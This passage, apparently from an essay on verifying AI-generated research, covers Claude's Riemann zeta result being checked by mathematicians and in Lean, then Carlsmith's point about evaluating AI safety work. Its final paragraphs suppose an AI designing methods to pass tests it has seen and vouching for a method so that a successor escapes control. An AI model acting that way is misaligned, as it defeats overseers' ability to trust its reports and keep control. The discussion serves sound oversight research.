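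Expert review and formal proof can support each other. In August 2026 Claude reached an unexpected result about the Riemann zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of its own finding and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. That caution is a good sign about Claude's process but weak evidence that the result is correct. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the argument, while Claude and another employee wrote a version in Lean, which people could check without trusting Claude.

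Carlsmith focuses mainly on AI safety research, which companies hope to hand over to AI systems. Some of this work is easy to evaluate. If an AI proposes a training method and says it makes models lie less, other researchers can repeat the training and measure how often the models lie. They should use tests that the AI hasn't seen, since it might otherwise have designed the method to pass them.

Suppose the AI also says the method will keep a much more capable model honest about things no human can check. Researchers can try the method on small models with planted faults, and ask a differently trained AI to look for flaws in the argument. But they can't observe the situation the claim is about, and the reasoning may be closer to philosophy than to mathematics. So they would have to rely partly on the first AI's honesty, and an AI that wanted its successor to escape control would have a motive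 to make the same claim.
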